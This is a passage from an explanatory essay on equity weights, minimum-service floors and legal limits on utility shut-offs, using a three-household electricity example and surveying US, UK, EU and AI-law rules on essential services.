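Researchers infer ε from people's choices. If a family pays well above its expected loss to insure a house, a dollar must be worth more to it after a fire than before, and the size of the extra payment suggests how much more. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, cites a range of 1.2 to 2.0 from a recent meta-analysis based partly on insurance and saving decisions. *New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK* put ε at 1.5,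 using data on insurance, saving, consumer demand and income tax.

The tax method assumes that lawmakers want every taxpayer to give up the same amount of welfare. Suppose someone pays 20% of their income in tax overall and 30% on the last dollar. Equal sacrifice then requires 0.7 = 0.8^ε, which makes ε about 1.6. This shows what lawmakers seem to believe about the value of money, but only if they are aiming for equal sacrifice.

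All of these methods use evidence from people who have money to insure, save, spend or pay in tax. Acland notes that academics know little about marginal utility outside the income range of roughly $14,000 to $140,000, after taxes and benefits and adjusted for household size. There is therefore the least evidence about the people the weights are most meant to help.

### The three households with weights

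The median income in the operator's area is $60,000. With ε at 1.4, the value the US government chose in 2023, the offers look like this:

| Household | Income | Offer per unit | Weight | Weighted offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $120,000 | $8 | 0.38 | $3.03 |
| B | $15,000 | $2 | 6.96 | $13.93 |
| C | none | $0 | no finite value | $0 with any finite weight |

B now comes first and gets the four units it wants, and A gets the other six. The weighted total is about $74, compared with $30 if A gets everything. Without weights, the new allocation is worth $56 instead of $80, so it counts as a $24 loss in efficiency.

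The choice of ε hardly matters here. B outranks A whenever a dollar from B counts for more than four dollars from A, which is true for any ε above two-thirds. But if A offered $40 a unit, A would get all ten units at an ε of 1.4, while B would come first at 1.5. Both values are well within the range of the estimates.

C still gets nothing. The formula gives an income of zero an infinite weight, and infinity times zero is undefined, so the analyst has to choose a finite weight. Any finite weight times C's offer of zero is zero. If each unit also costs $1 to deliver and A has to pay for C's, that dollar counts for only 38 cents, but serving C still lowers the total.

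### How close to zero the weights can work

Weights can, in theory, work for people who are almost as poor as C. Suppose a household's welfare is the natural logarithm of its income, plus an amount v if it has electricity. The most it would pay, p, leaves it exactly as well off as if it had kept its money and gone without:

ln(y − p) + v = ln(y), so p = y(1 − e^(−v))

The offer is proportional to income. With logarithmic utility, ε is 1 and the weight is the median income divided by y. Multiplying the offer by the weight gives the median income times (1 − e^(−v)), so the household's own income cancels out. For other values of ε, it cancels out approximately when the gain is small.

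The table shows five households that would all gain the same welfare, v = 0.01. The last column limits the weight to 5.

| Income | Most it would pay | Weight | Weighted offer | Weighted offer with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | $1,194 | 0.5 | $597 | $597 |
| $15,000 | $149 | 4 | $597 | $597 |
| $600 | $5.97 | 100 | $597 | $30 |
| $6 | 6 cents | 10,000 | $597 | 30 cents |
| $0 | $0 | no finite value | undefined | $0 |

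With equity weights, someone living on $6 a year counts as much as anyone else if the analyst knows exactly what their income is and how much they would pay, and lets the weight rise to 10,000. Real analyses rarely meet these conditions.

Acland recommends limiting weights to between 0.2 and 5. Without limits, effects on a few very poor people could outweigh effects on everyone else, which critics call the tyranny of the poor. He admits that these limits are arbitrary but thinks it matters more that analysts agree on a set. A cap also reduces the effect of bad data, since a 10-cent error in the offer from the household on $6 would change the uncapped total by $1,000. But with the cap, that household has almost no effect on the total.

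Analysts also often know only which income band people fall into. If they use the midpoint of a band from $0 to $20,000, everyone in it gets a weight of 6 when ε is 1. A household on $1,000 would offer $9.95, which would count for $60, a tenth of what it should. A household on $19,000 would count for $1,134, almost twice what it should.

Even where households are spread evenly across a band, the weight at the midpoint is lower than the average weight, because weights rise faster below the midpoint than they fall above it. Acland corrects for this by averaging the weights at the two ends of the band, then averaging the result with the midpoint weight. For a band from $20,000 to $50,000 with ε at 1.4, the midpoint weight is 2.13 and the ends average 2.97, so his method gives 2.55. The true average is 2.38, so his figure is slightly too high, but closer than the midpoint weight. The method doesn't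 work for a band that starts at zero, because the weight at the lower end is infinite.

An income of zero is also a poor guide to what someone has. A retiree living on large savings might report no income and get the highest weight available. Someone with no wages might receive government benefits, which is one reason Acland uses income after taxes and benefits. That measure gives many people without wages a finite weight and a positive offer, but a person with neither income nor savings still offers nothing.

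### Valuing health instead of offers

C offers $0, and multiplying that by a weight still gives $0, so it may help to apply the weight to something else. In the earlier disconnection example, C wanted $50 to give up power it already had, and a weight of 5 would turn that loss into $250. The weight can therefore protect C strongly against disconnection, even though it does nothing for C when the operator hands out power.

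Another option is to put the same price on everyone's health. US agencies value each expected death that a policy prevents at about $12 million, whatever the person's income. Suppose each of the first two units that any household receives reduces the chance of a death there by one in a million. Each of those units is then worth $12 in health benefits in all three homes. If the households' offers cover only comfort and convenience, the operator can add the $12 to the offer for each of those units.

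| What the operator maximizes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted offers | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Offers plus the health value | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted offers plus the health value | 4 | 4 | 2 |

C gets power in both of the last two rows, but this depends on the dollar value assigned to health. If that value were only $5 a unit, C would get nothing without weights, because A's $8 offers for comfort would outrank C's health. Weights reduce the value of A's comfort to $3.03 a unit, so C would still get two units. Weights can therefore help C indirectly, by making richer households' offers count for less, once the objective includes something that C gains.

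HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to assessing public spending, describes a broader measure of this kind, a standard price for a one-point change in a person's life satisfaction (on a scale from 0 to 10) lasting one year. An analyst could use it to count a loss of well-being that C could not pay to avoid.

The economist Arnold Harberger, a longtime critic of equity weights, proposed in the 1980s that analysts instead count the value society places on meeting poor people's basic needs. This could include C regardless of what C can pay. But if that value comes from what other people would give, C depends on their generosity, much as in Posner's exception for people whom someone wealthy cares about.

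Applying income weights to a uniform value of life would produce strange results. With a median income of $75,000 and ε at 1.4, preventing a death would be worth about $56 million in a household on $25,000 and $320,000 in one on $1 million. In its final 2023 guidance, the US government told agencies not to do this, on the grounds that a uniform value already includes the weights. This is the same cancellation as in the table of five households, and it is exact only if people's willingness to pay for safety rises by 1.4% for every 1% rise in income. Most studies of American wages suggest about 0.5% to 0.7%. A uniform value seems easier to defend as a moral judgment that lives count equally than as a result of this arithmetic.

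### Official weights in the United States and Britain

In 2023 the White House's Office of Management and Budget published the weight formula in a footnote to its revised Circular A-4, the guidance on analyzing regulations. Agencies could use the weights but did not have to. While working at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024, Acland took part in the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal for rules and notices. The Trump administration rescinded the revised guidance in early 2025, before agencies had much time to try the weights, so there is almost no American evidence on whether the weights would have changed decisions.

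The February 2026 edition of Britain's Green Book sets the exponent at 1.3. Analysts first adjust household incomes for size and composition, because a single person lives better than a family of four on the same income. They then divide the national median by the affected group's median and raise the result to that power. A group on a quarter of the national median gets a weight of about 6.1.

Weighting is optional, and analysts who use it must also show the unweighted results. If a proposal aims to redistribute income or would greatly change who gets what, HM Treasury asks for an estimate of how it affects different groups' welfare. An official then makes what the guide calls a balanced judgment about value for money, which also considers risks and effects that can't be priced. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* reports that the new edition emphasizes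 analyzing effects on different groups but adds no major guidance on how to do it.

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses a different value, 1.0, for almost the same quantity when comparing benefits now with benefits to a richer society later. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended 1.25 for both purposes and considered anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible. For the group on a quarter of the median, moving from 1.3 to 1.25 would lower the weight from about 6.1 to 5.7. That change is small compared with the range of weights that the plausible values give, which is 4 to 8. The Treasury published its response in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). University of York (2026) reports that the government cut its headline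 discount rate from 3.5% to 3%.

Choosing ε may be easier than working out who really benefits. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (May 2026) examines the department's own method for using the weights and considers how a transport project's benefits can pass into other markets.

Suppose, for example, that a new bus route saves £100 worth of time for tenants with half the median income. The UK formula gives them a weight of 2.46, so the benefit counts as £246. But if the route makes the area more popular, rents may rise. If £60 of the gain goes to landlords with twice the median income, whose weight is 0.41, the weighted benefit is only about £123. An analyst who looked only at who rides the bus would report about twice the correct figure.

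### The case for keeping efficiency separate

Every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter opposing the weights in the draft US guidance, as did two recent editors of the field's main journal. Harberger was one of the signers. Many opponents of weights still want agencies to report how a policy affects different income groups, but they object to including a judgment about fairness in a number that officials use to measure efficiency, especially when voters have never agreed on the weights. They think an agency should report that the operator's reallocation loses $24 and that B gains from it, and leave the choice to politicians.

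Acland replies that an unweighted total is already biased, because the same improvement in someone's life is valued at fewer dollars when that person is poorer. Marc Fleurbaey and Rossi Abi-Rafeh, economists who work on welfare measurement, have also defended weights against the idea that analysts can ignore distribution. Britain's rule that analysts show both the weighted and unweighted totals seems a sensible compromise, because a minister can then see both the $24 loss and the reason someone might accept it.

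Critics also object to how much waste the weights would allow. If the median income is $75,000 and ε is 1.4, a dollar counts for less than 3 cents when it belongs to a household with an income of $1 million. Transferring that dollar to a median-income household would raise the weighted total even if 97 cents were lost along the way. If the recipient's income were $25,000, the loss could exceed 99 cents.

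Weights can also produce odd results when a project protects rich and poor people together. Suppose a flood barrier removes a 1% risk of losing each house on a street, and every house is worth its owner's annual income. Protecting a $50,000 house counts for $882, while protecting a $400,000 house counts for only $384. A street with one of each scores $1,266, while a street with two of the cheaper houses scores $1,764. A poor family could therefore be denied a flood barrier because its neighbor is rich. The formula also uses the value of a single extra dollar, which is a poor measure of the harm of losing an entire house.

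Weighting can also stop a program from collecting debts. Suppose B owes the utility $200, and other customers on the median income will cover it if B doesn't pay. Collecting the debt gains the others $200 but costs B the equivalent of $1,393, so a program using these weights would never collect it. It would also transfer money from the other customers to B until their incomes were much closer. Some people would stop paying their bills or work less if they expected this. A planner can include those responses in the calculation, but a program that uses only today's bills and incomes will leave them out.

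### Using taxes instead

In 1994, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow and the economist Steven Shavell made the best-known argument that any redistribution should be done through taxes. A rule that gives people less as their income rises discourages them from earning more, just as an income tax does. If the rule also sends resources to people who are willing to pay less for them than others are, it causes a second loss that a tax redistributing the same amount would avoid.

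In the operator's choice, for example, weighting gives B four units that B values at $8 in total and A values at $32. If A instead kept the units and paid B $20, each household would be $12 better off than under the weighted allocation. The weighted total would rise from about $74 to $162, so the payment is better even by the weighted measure.

Cash could also help C, which no weight can do because C's offer is zero. If C received the $20, it might be willing to pay for electricity. Anyone whose main concern is C has good reason to prefer a tax and a cash payment, provided the payment arrives.

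But Feldstein's reply about public prices applies here too, since the ideal transfer may never be made. If it is not, B has neither the power nor the $20. The choice is then between the weighted and unweighted allocations, and showing that the transfer would be better than either does not help to decide between them.

The legal scholar Zachary Liscow argues that policies chosen for efficiency tend to favor rich people because they can pay more for what they want. Taxes would have to offset this repeatedly, and in practice they often don't. Supporters of the efficiency test sometimes answer that gains and losses will even out over many projects. That could happen if each project helped a random group of people, but a test based on willingness to pay favors those with more money every time.

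The argument for taxes is therefore stronger where government benefits are generous and respond quickly to hardship, because weights in a utility's objective would then add waste and complication for little gain. But where a household can go months without help, weights may be the only redistribution available to households like B. Weights on offers don't help C in either case.

### The weights already inside algorithms

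A learning system always weights its records in some way. If it minimizes average error, each record counts equally, so a group's influence depends on how many records it has.

An auditor can often infer the weights implied by a system's choices. When the operator gives a unit to A for $8 instead of to B for $2, it treats a dollar from B as worth no more than four dollars from A. The bank in the earlier example earned $300 from an honest large-balance customer and $20 from an honest small-balance one, so it treated wrongly refusing the first as 15 times as bad as wrongly refusing the second.

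The same method gives the weight needed to change a decision. The bank expected to earn $19 from the small-balance applicant, after allowing for the chance of fraud, and to lose $45 to fraud. A weight above about 2.4 on the earnings would get the applicant an account.

If an operator gives C two units that A wanted, no finite weight on their offers can explain the choice, so the auditor can infer that the operator either made a mistake or values something other than willingness to pay. That ambiguity limits the method, because a system that misjudges what someone would gain, due to bad data, can look as if it gives that person a low weight.

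Fairness rules for algorithms typically require some rate, such as the share of applicants accepted, to be similar across groups. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Lily Hu and Yiling Chen (2020) found that tightening such a rule can leave both groups worse off. For example, a lender that approves 80% of one group and 60% of another could satisfy an equal-approval rule by approving 55% of each. If approval is good for applicants, this change lowers the weighted total of the two groups' welfare under any positive weights. Requiring equal rates is therefore a poor substitute for deciding how much each group's welfare should count.

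*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies weights to the training of language models. Developers want models to reflect many people's preferences, but asking people is expensive, so they often have another AI system guess what a person would prefer. The guesses are better for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues measure how accurately the training data represent each person, then choose whom to ask to maximize a weighted total of those scores. They can give extra weight to a chosen group and to anyone the data currently represent badly.

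They prove that maximizing an unweighted average can leave a group below its acceptable minimum even when there are enough questions to bring every group up to its minimum. Suppose there is time for one question, which would raise one person's score by 0.1 or another's by 0.2. The unweighted average favors the second person, even if only the first is below the minimum. Giving the first person more than twice the second's weight reverses the choice. More generally, whenever every group's minimum can be met, there are positive weights for which at least one optimal solution meets them all.

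This is consistent with the result for C because the two totals measure different things. Ding and colleagues score how well the data represent a person, and asking that person a question can raise the score whether or not they have money. C's willingness to pay, however, stays at zero no matter how much power C receives. Weights can guarantee a minimum when the quantity they multiply changes with what people get. Finding the right weights also requires knowing the minimums in advance, since these weights have the same function as the minimums' shadow prices.

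This version of the method gave extra weight to a chosen group and to badly represented people. When 20% of the answers came from people's recorded preferences and the rest from AI guesses, it closed 75% to 86% of the accuracy gap between models trained only on guesses and models trained only on recorded answers. The preferences in these tests were synthetic, so the results show that the weights can steer a system but not how much real users would benefit.

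Income weights would be harder to use for electricity, because the operator would need to know each household's income. Acland suggests using detailed survey data on individuals to avoid the errors that come from income bands. That works for assessing a regulation, which requires only a representative sample, but a program that decides whose power to cut needs data on each household. A company that collected this data to give poor customers more weight could also use it to estimate what richer ones would pay.

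## Minimum-service constraints and legal floors

An equity weight multiplies what a household offers to pay, so it cannot help household C, which offers nothing. A constraint is a condition that a solution must meet whatever the objective is. It can help C directly because it can apply to the power a household receives instead of the money it would pay.

### The three households with a floor

Suppose the operator still has ten units and still maximizes 8a + 2b + 0c, but now has to give every household at least two units. B and C get two each, and the other six go to A, who offers the most. The total is 6 × $8 + 2 × $2 = $52, compared with $80 without the floor. C's two units account for $16 of the difference and B's for $12.

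The shadow price of a constraint is how much the operator's objective falls when the constraint tightens by one unit. Guaranteeing C one more unit costs $8, because A would have paid $8 for it and C pays nothing. Guaranteeing B one more costs $6, because B pays $2 toward it. C wants only two units, so in practice the $8 is what the operator would gain by cutting C's guarantee to one.

With the same figures, a regulator that wanted to replace the floor with a subsidy would have to pay the operator a bonus of $6 for each unit delivered to B and $8 for each unit delivered to C to match A's offer. Multiplying B's $2 offer by a weight of four would have the same effect as the $6 bonus, but no weight could replace C's bonus because C offers nothing.

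To set the bonus, the regulator would need to know A's offer. With a bonus of $7.99 a unit, C would get nothing, and with $8.01 it would get both units. If A's offer then rose to $40 in a heat wave, C would lose both units again. With a floor, C keeps its two units and the shadow price rises to $40. With sixteen units and free delivery, the shadow price falls to zero, and if delivery costs $1 a unit, it is $1. A constraint therefore acts like a weight that adjusts to the size each situation requires.

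This adjustment can do harm if nobody monitors it. If A were a clinic that would pay $500 a unit to keep its vaccines cold, it would still lose four units to the floor. If the shadow price rises suddenly, a regulator has reason to check who is giving up power and why.

### Weights above the floor

The floor gives B only two of the four units it wants. The equity weights from the earlier example put B's offers ahead of A's, so adding them changes who gets the power above the floor.

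| Rule | A | B | C | Total offers, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights or floor | 10 | 0 | 0 | $80 |
| Weights | 6 | 4 | 0 | $56 |
| Floor of two units | 6 | 2 | 2 | $52 |
| Weights and floor | 4 | 4 | 2 | $40 |

The case for using both a floor and weights is that the floor protects C, while the weights give B a better claim to power above the minimum. A floor also makes it easier to justify capping the weights. A cap of five gives households with tiny incomes almost no influence, but this matters less if they are guaranteed a basic supply.

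The combination loses half of the original $80, and the operator has to know everyone's income to apply the weights. In this example, a larger floor would achieve the same result without that information. If every household were entitled to as many units as it wanted, up to four, A and B would each get four and C would get two. Weights are more useful when the remaining power has many possible uses and a regulator cannot write a minimum for each one.

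### How a floor can fail

If the operator has only five units, it cannot give three households two each. Software that treats the floor as absolute will find no solution, so its designers need a fallback. If they tell it to miss the floor by as little as possible and otherwise maximize the total, the original problem recurs: A and B get two units each and C gets one, because shorting C costs the least money. Sharing the shortage equally or putting medical needs first would avoid this, but someone has to choose that rule before the shortage.

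A small fine can have a similar effect. Suppose the operator again has ten units and pays a $7 fine for each unit by which it misses the floor. It gives up $6 by supplying a unit to household B, which has a little money, so it supplies B. It would give up $8 by supplying a unit to household C, which has no money, so it pays the fine instead.

A firm that meets the floor also has no reason to exceed it, so an eleventh unit would go to A. California's utilities commission decided that its rules on shut-offs in heat waves were too weak and ordered the largest utilities to propose better ones. The commission found that their proposals would have changed very little (Lazo, 2026, *California Restricts Utility Shutoffs As Dangerous Heat Spreads*). The utilities also missed the commission's May 2026 deadline for new rules.

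Limiting a floor to poor households creates a cutoff. If only households with incomes under $20,000 qualify, a household with $21,000 has no protection and may pay higher rates to fund protection for others. A universal floor avoids the cutoff and costs nothing extra for households like A that would buy their minimum anyway.

It can also be hard to find the people a floor is meant to cover. Verclas and Hsieh (2018) report in *From Utility Disconnection to Universal Access* that about 14% of Xcel's Minnesota customers were behind on their bills in 2017, but monthly requests for the state's winter protection never exceeded 2.77% of its customers. Some of those who were behind but didn't request protection could probably pay or had made other arrangements, but Verclas and Hsieh also describe limited outreach and difficulty finding customers who rely on medical equipment.

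### Legal limits on shut-offs

More than 40 US states limit when regulated utilities may disconnect households (Memmott, Carley and colleagues, 2023, *Utility disconnection protections and the incidence of energy insecurity*). In 2021, 29 states had seasonal protections and 23 had temperature-based rules, and some had both.

Protection from utility shutoffs is more common in winter than in summer. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) counted 19 states, plus Washington, D.C., with rules against disconnections in extreme heat. The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws to Prevent Utility Shutoffs During Extreme Heat* (2026) reports such rules in half the states. The counts probably differ because they include different rules. According to NEADA's *Summer Cooling Update* (2026), most summer rules apply only during extreme heat and protect people less than winter bans do.

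If a ban on utility shut-offs applies only on days with dangerous temperatures, a utility can often disconnect a household on a mild Tuesday and leave it without power when a heat wave arrives on Friday. A ban that covers fixed dates avoids this, but shut-offs tend to rise just before it starts and after it ends.

Most states also protect people who need electricity for medical equipment, though Verclas and Hsieh found seven that did not in 2018. The patient usually needs a certificate from a medical professional. Some states require a new one as often as every 30 days, while Minnesota's lasts six months. Someone who is too ill or too poor to see a doctor could therefore lose protection intended for them.

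Notice rules give a household time to find money or challenge a mistake. In *Memphis Light v. Craft* (1978), a case about a city-owned utility, the US Supreme Court recognized a right to notice before a shut-off. Verclas and Hsieh say the Court has given all customers this right, but customers of private companies depend mainly on state rules. These rules also need enforcement. In September 2026 a Minnesota cooperative had to agree to give customers additional notices before disconnecting them, according to *Attorney General Ellison secures protections for customers of Minnesota Valley Cooperative* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

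Many protections require the household to keep paying something. Under the Michigan winter plan that Verclas and Hsieh describe, low-income customers pay at least 7% of their estimated annual bill each month, plus a twelfth of what they already owe. A household with an annual bill of $1,800 and a debt of $1,200 would pay $126 + $100 = $226 a month. Household C could not pay that, and would lose the protection unless it qualified as a senior household, which pays nothing during the winter.

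### Minnesota's conditions on remote shut-offs

In November 2024, Minnesota regulators let Xcel keep disconnecting customers remotely, but added conditions. Jossi reported that Xcel could not send a disconnection notice until a customer owed $180, or disconnect anyone who owed less than $300. It had to wait ten days after the notice instead of five, and contact the customer by voicemail and at least one other electronic method.

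Xcel also agreed to reconnect customers who paid 10% of their debt instead of half. On the average debt in October 2024, 10% would be about $44. Customers who could not afford that could still negotiate. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Public Utilities Commission looks at utility metrics for safety* (2024) adds that Xcel had to consider each household's finances when arranging payments.

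The $300 minimum deliberately restores the protection that households with small debts once had by accident, when disconnecting them required the cost of a home visit. It works however cheap the switch becomes, but it only delays disconnection for a household that cannot pay. If C's bill is $100 a month and C pays nothing, C owes $300 after three months.

Xcel now reconnects disconnected customers remotely during extreme heat and when air pollution reaches a set level. When regulators brought back the home visit in February 2026, they also told Xcel to waive its reconnection fees in these cases. Reconnection matters because a ban on new shut-offs doesn't help homes that have already lost power.

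Two Minnesota rules apply to every electric utility in the state, including municipal utilities and cooperatives. One bans shut-offs in any county under an excessive heat watch, heat advisory or excessive heat warning. The other, the Cold Weather Rule, protects households that make and keep a payment plan from shut-offs between October 1 and April 30, according to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Shut off protection year round*. The utility must offer a plan that is reasonable for the household's finances and leave the power on during an appeal.

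As Verclas and Hsieh described it in 2018, the winter rule capped payments at 10% of income for households with no more than half the state's median income. C has no income and so would not have to pay anything, which means the rule could in principle protect C completely. But C would have to apply and have the account in its own name. A household that misses payments under its plan can lose its power, and the utility does not have to offer another plan until the next winter.

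Customers do not always get the payment plan the law entitles them to. Commissioner Audrey Partridge played a recorded call in which Xcel turned down a grieving customer's offer, then told the company that it was not treating people as it was "obligated to do", MPR News reported. The Citizens Utility Board of Minnesota had received similar complaints about inflexible plans. If a customer-service agent or a program can refuse a plan without anyone checking, the legal floor may protect only customers who know how to appeal.

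### Who is exempt from the Texas heat rule

Texas bars retail electricity providers from disconnecting customers for nonpayment in a county that is under a heat advisory or was under one in the previous two days. The rule does not cover municipal utilities or cooperatives, which answer to city councils and member boards. In *What the Data Says About Electricity Shutoffs During Sweltering Texas Summers*, Masum (2026) used federal shut-off data to examine what the exempt utilities did.

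In July 2024, Georgetown's city utility made two disconnections per 10,000 homes, while Garland's made 250. Compared with the previous spring, the midsummer disconnection rate fell by 98% in Georgetown and 94% in San Antonio, but only 17% in Garland. In Castroville, a town with about 1,285 accounts, it rose by 62%.

Disconnections across the state's municipal utilities were 66% lower in July and August than in spring, although final notices rose slightly. This suggests that many cities limit shut-offs in the heat without a state rule, though Masum notes that the timing of collections could also explain the drop. Disconnections rose from 8% of notices in August to 31% in October, so some utilities may have postponed shut-offs instead of preventing them. In either case, a household's protection depends on its city.

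Many states besides Texas leave these utilities out. Memmott and colleagues report that only 11 states regulate municipal utilities and 16 regulate cooperatives. Local utilities may have more generous policies than their state, but a statewide ban often doesn't apply to those that don't.

### What the pandemic bans did

In 2020, 34 states and Washington, D.C., temporarily banned regulated utilities from disconnecting households for nonpayment. Memmott and colleagues used the differences between states, and between utilities within a state, to estimate the bans' effects. They surveyed a national sample of households with incomes up to twice the federal poverty level, returning to the same people four times between April 2020 and June 2021. The number of respondents fell from 2,831 in the first round to 1,378 in the last.

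Respondents reported the months in which they had lost power because of unpaid bills, cut back on necessities such as food or medicine to pay for energy, or received help with an energy bill. The researchers compared months when a household was under a ban with months when it, or a similar household, was not. Their model controlled for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country in the same month. It also accounted for race, income, household size, young children, government aid and type of utility.

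A mandatory ban on disconnections reduced a low-income household's chance of losing power in a given month by 2.7 percentage points, from about 2.8% to almost zero. The paper gives the lower rate as 0.01%, but its own figures imply about 0.1%. The share of these households that went without necessities such as food and medicine to pay an energy bill fell from 10.6% to 8.1%.

Memmott and colleagues also estimate that the bans spared about 69,000 low-income households from disconnection in the pandemic's first year. That figure looks far too low. At 27 disconnections prevented per 1,000 households, a ban covering three million households would prevent about 81,000 in a single month, and the actual bans covered many more people for longer.

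The main result is fairly convincing. In May 2020, households with and without protection were similar in race, income and employment. Protected households were more likely to have an investor-owned utility (86% versus 42%), but the model adjusts for that. The survey began after most bans did, so it could not show whether the two groups had been following similar trends beforehand. The researchers checked earlier disconnection rates separately and found nothing that changed their conclusion. Respondents may also have misremembered dates, and half the sample had dropped out by the end.

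The study is less informative about voluntary promises and ordinary winter bans. Mandatory bans covered 39% of the monthly observations. Adding voluntary bans raised this to 41%, and adding seasonal ones raised it to 42%. Memmott and colleagues suggest that these weaker protections were not preventing disconnections, since including them hardly changed the estimates. But with so few extra observations, the average would have barely moved even if the weaker protections had worked well.

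With the bans in place, households with a child under five were still 4.5 percentage points more likely to be disconnected in a given month than otherwise similar households, and Black and Hispanic households also faced a higher risk.

### Debts that outlast a ban

Xcel objects to another moratorium, arguing that the last one let debts grow and reduced customers' contact with aid programs. The concern about debt is well founded. Memmott and colleagues cite a NEADA estimate that Americans' unpaid utility bills grew from $12 billion before the pandemic to $32 billion at the end of 2020. People also lost income in 2020, so the moratoriums did not cause all of the increase.

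A Minnesota household that is billed $150 a month from October but can pay only $75 would owe $300 by the end of January. Without winter protection, a utility that used Xcel's minimum balance for disconnection could then shut off its power. If the utility accepts $75 a month under the Cold Weather Rule, the household keeps its power until spring but owes $525 on May 1. The rule delays the risk of disconnection until after the coldest months but does not resolve the debt. Xcel's shut-offs followed this pattern in 2017, when it disconnected between 167 and 355 accounts in each month from November to March, and 1,814 in July.

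There is less evidence for Xcel's claim about contact. In the survey, households under a mandatory ban were 1.4 percentage points less likely to receive help with an energy bill, from a base of about 10%. This is consistent with Xcel's claim, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The measure also included help from relatives and payday loans, and less need for those would be a good outcome.

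A state can keep the ban and fix both problems by requiring utilities to contact customers who fall behind, enroll eligible ones in aid automatically and pay down old debts. California spent more than $1.5 billion on overdue utility bills after its moratorium. In 2026 Minnesota approved a program for Xcel customers with old debts, funded partly by shareholders. These measures work for people who can pay future bills once the debt is gone. C also needs a bill tied to its income, or a public decision that someone else will pay for its basic supply.

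Some advocates would go further and end disconnection for debt altogether. The Energy Equity Project's *From Fame to Shame….And Back Again* (2026) points out that regulators imposed the pandemic bans quickly, under their existing general powers, and argues that no law requires utilities to disconnect people who cannot afford their bills. This is good evidence that a ban is possible. But the pandemic bans don't show how many customers who can pay would stop paying under a permanent ban, because those bans were temporary and everyone knew the bills would still come due.

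A guaranteed minimum can come with a power limit. Since 2022, when a household doesn't pay, the French supplier EDF has generally limited the household's supply to 1 kilovolt-ampere instead of cutting it off. That can run lights, a refrigerator and a phone charger, but not electric heating. This limit is close to the two-unit floor in the example. The reduced supply keeps food and some medicines cold, limits the debt and still gives the customer a reason to pay.

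### Duties to serve in other fields

Many businesses have long had a duty to serve everyone on equal terms. A railroad or an electric utility usually cannot turn away a customer out of dislike, but it can require payment of the published price. The duty therefore helps people who face prejudice but not people who have no money.

The US Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 requires hospitals that take part in Medicare and have an emergency department to examine anyone who comes in, and to stabilize anyone with an emergency condition, whether or not they can pay. The hospital can bill the patient afterward. Its duty ends once the patient is stable, so the law covers emergency treatment for a diabetic who collapses but not the insulin that would have prevented the collapse. Congress provided no funding for this care, so hospitals have to find the money elsewhere.

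The Water Industry Act 1999 bars water companies in England and Wales from disconnecting homes for unpaid bills, though they can still pursue the debt in court. The protection applies all year and doesn't require proof of poverty or illness, so it avoids most of the gaps in American electricity rules. However, water is cheaper to supply than electric heat, so other customers can cover the losses more easily.

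The European Union's Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 gives legal residents a right to a basic bank account, free or for a reasonable fee. A bank cannot turn someone away because their small balance would earn it too little, as the bank in the earlier example did. It must still refuse an account that would break money-laundering rules.

### What AI laws require

Several AI laws in force in late 2026 cover decisions about essential services. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "high-impact" systems in areas such as energy, drinking water, health care, loans and public benefits. It requires companies to manage risks, explain results where possible and provide human oversight. California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, requires a qualified health professional, not an algorithm alone, to decide whether an insurer can deny care as medically unnecessary.

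Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans AI systems built to discriminate unlawfully against protected groups and bars government from using social scores to treat people unfairly. The act does not include poverty as a protected characteristic. Colorado legislators postponed the state's 2024 AI law before it could take effect. In its original form, that law relied on notices, reasons for decisions and a chance to appeal to a person.

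The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of social scoring since February 2025. It also classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who gets essential benefits and services, or if anyone uses them to score people's credit. Credit scores can determine access to housing, electricity and telephone service, according to its preamble. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, good data and human oversight. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

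All of these laws regulate how a company or agency reaches a decision, and none requires it to serve someone who cannot pay. Fair process would help a customer with an incorrect bill or a wrongly low score. But if an accurate system recommends disconnecting C over a real debt of $200, the utility could explain the reason, have an employee review the case, confirm that the system treats every race equally, and still turn off the power.

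The duty to keep C connected has to come from the law on the service itself. In the EU, a 2024 amendment to the electricity directive requires member states to protect vulnerable and energy-poor customers fully from disconnection, by banning it or by equivalent means. This requirement applies whether a clerk or an algorithm makes the decision.
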